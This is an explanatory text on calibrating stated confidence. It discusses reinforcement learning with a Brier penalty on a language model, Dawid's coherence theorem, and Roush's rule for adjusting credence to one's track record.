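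The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones from some questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty in writing and then stated its confidence. The table compares the results on HotpotQA with the average on six other sets of questions.

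| Source of the confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
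| Reward with Brier penalty, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward did more than rescale the stated confidence. After ordinary training, the stated figures were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and no increasing function could have fixed that. After training with the Brier penalty, their AUROC was 0.69. The model's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 after ordinary training, so the model may already have had much of the information without having learned to state it. This gives some support to the view that better numbers can come from what a model already has. But the two rewards produced different models, so the comparison can't show that the first model held the beliefs the second one states.

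Asking for a written analysis explains little of the gain. Adding this request to the model with the ordinary reward reduced the ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model with the Brier penalty raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

As with fitted temperatures, the improvement only partly carried over to the other sets, where an ECE of 0.21 is still large. A version trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on the other sets. Showing the model examples of uncertainty analysis before the mathematics training lowered these figures to 0.08 and 0.18, but accuracy on the other sets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

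Damani and colleagues also sampled the model repeatedly on the same question and added up its confidence in the different answers it gave. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. On HotpotQA the totals stayed close to 1. On other datasets they were often too high, though less so than after ordinary training. A correction based only on the stated number can't improve calibration without making coherent probabilities incoherent, but training doesn't have that limit because it can change how the model arrives at each number. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and a Brier penalty, and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

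A probability that the model reaches by reasoning about a question belongs more clearly to the model than one computed by a script. It is also further from the original model, since training can change any of the weights, whereas temperature scaling changes one constant. And the model may have learned only to state figures that earn a reward. Damani and colleagues improved accuracy by weighting repeated answers by their stated confidence, which shows that the researchers could use the number. Showing that the model uses it too would require a test of abstention or betting.

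### Why a coherent forecaster finds nothing to correct

Unlike a model with fixed weights, a person can learn from how her forecasts turned out. The well-calibrated counterpart that Seidenfeld describes is a better guide than the original forecaster, so he asked why overconfident forecasters can't apply the correction to themselves. The obstacle is Dawid's theorem that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated.

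Suppose that a forecaster gives a probability of rain each evening and learns the outcome before he makes the next forecast. He has coherent probabilities for everything he could ever observe, and each forecast is what they imply given all he has seen so far. Someone then picks days on which to test him. She may use any rule she likes, such as "days when he says about 0.95" or "days after a wet day", provided that she decides whether to include a day before she sees its weather. Write $Y_i$ for the outcome on the i-th chosen day (1 for rain, 0 for none) and $F_i$ for his forecast. Dawid proves that, if the chosen days never run out, the forecaster must give a probability of 1 to

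$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(Y_i - F_i) \to 0$$

In Dawid's proof, each forecast is the forecaster's expectation of the outcome, so each gap $Y_i - F_i$ has an expected value of zero given what he knew the evening before, and its variance is at most 1/4. Dawid divides the first gap by 1, the second by 2, and so on, then adds the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds ¼(1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, so the sum converges to a finite value. A standard lemma then implies that the average of the gaps goes to zero.

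Suppose it rained on only 800 of the 1,000 days to which the forecaster gave a 0.95 probability of rain. By his own probabilities, these days were independent, each with a 95% chance of rain. The shortfall of 150 wet days is almost 22 standard deviations, and he has to attribute it to bad luck. His forecast for tomorrow already takes the whole record into account. If it is still 0.95, replacing it with 0.80 would give one event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid therefore calls recalibrating such forecasts incoherent.

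Dawid counts this against the theory of coherence more than against recalibration. Sensible forecasters think they might be miscalibrated, and it is unreasonable for a theory to require them to give this a probability of zero. He advises a forecaster to treat his own probabilities like a program for medical diagnosis, which he would use while it worked and change when its record discredited it. Dawid admits that this is incoherent and isn't guaranteed to improve the forecasts. Joseph Kadane replied in a published comment that nobody could have such a complete set of probabilities, since it would have to cover every future discovery and its effect on every forecast. That seems right, so the theorem is a weak reason for a real forecaster to ignore a bad record.

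Oakes (1985) shows that no fixed forecasting method can guarantee calibration in every possible world, even if it takes the forecaster's past record into account. He imagines weather that depends on the forecast, so that it rains on 80% of the days when the forecast is 0.30 and on 20% of the days when it is 0.80, with a similar mismatch for every other forecast. Forecasters who randomize can avoid this problem, because the weather can't depend on a number they haven't yet drawn.

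The theorem also allows correction when feedback comes late. Suppose someone answers 1,000 questions before she sees any results. She thinks there is a five in six chance that her method is right 98% of the time on such questions, and a one in six chance that it is right only 80% of the time. Her credence in each answer is the weighted average, 0.95. If she then learns that 800 answers were right, she becomes almost certain that the lower figure is correct, and her credence in the next answer drops to 0.80. She has corrected herself without being incoherent, because she assigned the 0.95 before she saw the results.

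### Adjusting one's credence to one's reliability

In *Second Guessing* (2009), the philosopher Roush argues that rationality requires self-correction. Her example is a witness who saw a crime at close range and is 95% confident that John is the murderer, but then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. The witness has learned nothing new about John. Evidence about one's own reliability is common. Christensen's *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (2016) mentions lack of sleep, alcohol and emotional ties as sources of such evidence.

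Roush writes P for the witness's credences and PR for objective probability. Her rule is

$$P\bigl(q \mid P(q)=n \;\text{ and }\; PR(q \mid P(q)=n)=z\bigr) = z$$

Under Roush's rule, if your credence in q is n, and q has an objective probability of z when your credence in it is n, then your credence should be z. These two conditions imply that the objective probability of q is z, and by the Principal Principle your credence should match it. The witness should therefore lower her credence from 0.95 to 0.80 if she learns that she is right 80% of the time when she is that confident. Someone who learns that she is underconfident should raise her credence.

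The rule conflicts with the idea that a rational person never disapproves of her own credences. Roush accepts that being 95% confident is no reason by itself to have some other level of confidence, but she denies that this still holds once someone has information about her own reliability. On her view, the witness should take the external approach to her own belief and treat it like anyone else's, as evidence to be weighed by its track record.

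The rule needs some uncertainty. If the witness were certain of the whole condition, learning it could not change anything, and her credence would have to be both 0.95 and 0.80. Roush prefers to drop certainty about one's own credences, on the ground that what someone believes is an empirical matter. But a little uncertainty isn't enough. If the witness's credence in q given the condition is 0.80, and her overall credence in q is 0.95, the laws of probability allow her to be at most 25% confident in the condition, because

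$$0.95 \le 0.80\,P(\text{condition}) + 1 - P(\text{condition})$$

Someone who is nearly sure of her poor record and still has a credence of 0.95 is therefore breaking either Roush's rule or the laws of probability. Roush accepts that this state violates the Principal Principle, and she intends her rule to get people out of it. The rule works most smoothly for someone who has just learned her record, such as the person with 1,000 answers, who at first gave the lower success rate only a one in six chance. A forecaster who has known his record all along, as Dawid's has, can't treat it as new evidence.

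Roush argues that self-correction need not go on forever, because the witness should stop once the evidence about her reliability runs out. After moving from 0.95 to 0.80, she could ask how reliable she is when her credence is 0.80. To answer, she would need a record of cases in which she started at 0.95 and moved to 0.80, and she probably has few of them. Using her record for judgments that started at 0.80 would be a mistake.

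White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, is more hesitant about whether people should regard their own beliefs as instrument readings. If I treat your beliefs and mine alike, it seems I can't reasonably trust mine when we disagree, unless I already had reason to think I am right more often. White uses probabilistic arguments to suggest that this problem may be less serious than it looks.

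Roush gives a different answer for a case in which two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $45 and the other $43. The two answers can't both be more likely right than wrong, because at most one can be right. Neither friend can apply the rule without knowing more, such as which of them tends to be right when they disagree.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* traces a simple version of the thermometer idea to White: a person's credence in a conclusion should match how reliable she would have expected to be about it beforehand. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz object that this ignores how well she reasoned. Suppose Anton and Ana see the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, Anton by good reasoning and Ana by bad. Both learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. On the simple version, each should be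 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton gains nothing from having reasoned well. Sliwa and Horowitz think both should be 60% confident in the conclusion the evidence supports. But Ana can't follow this advice, because she doesn't know which conclusion that is.

Roush's rule falls between these positions. It starts from the credence a person formed from her own reading of the evidence, so a stronger case still leads to a higher number. However, it treats Anton and Ana the same if they started with the same confidence and have the same record, even though Anton was right about the evidence.

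*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating one's own reasoning as an instrument can't coherently accommodate the usual view of self-doubt when people are uncertain about what rationality itself requires. A witness can check her eyesight against a record, but she needs some standard of reasoning to interpret the record.

### The credence held, supported and adopted

"The forecaster's probability" can refer to three different numbers. The table gives them for the model from the opening example and for the witness, assuming that witnesses as confident as she is are right 80% of the time.

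| | The witness | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| Credence it has | 0.95 | Disputed; the raw 0.95 is one candidate |
| Credence its record supports | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Credence it adopts after learning the record | Her decision | None until it receives the record |

The numbers can all differ. The witness might settle on 0.88 because she had a better view than most witnesses, and she could be right, since she knows things besides the record. A fitted temperature gives the number in the middle row. People who say the correction uncovers a credence think the first two rows agree for the model. Roush's argument doesn't help those people, because her rule is about what someone should come to believe, and it would be pointless if they already believed it.

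A model can fit the last row if an analyst puts its record in the prompt, for example by telling it that 800 of its last 1,000 answers given at 95% confidence were right. If the model then reasoned from that record to a confidence of 0.80, it would have done what Roush asks of the witness. The analyst would need a new calibration set to check the result, because the old record came from prompts that didn't include this information.

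The model might also repeat a percentage it had seen. To find out, the analyst could give it the success rates for answers given with 95% and 70% confidence, then ask about an answer given with 85% confidence, so it would have no figure to copy. She could also show it another model's record, or its own record in chemistry before a question about history. A model that treated the record as evidence about itself should respond most to its own results on similar questions. It should also turn down bets it accepted before seeing the record.
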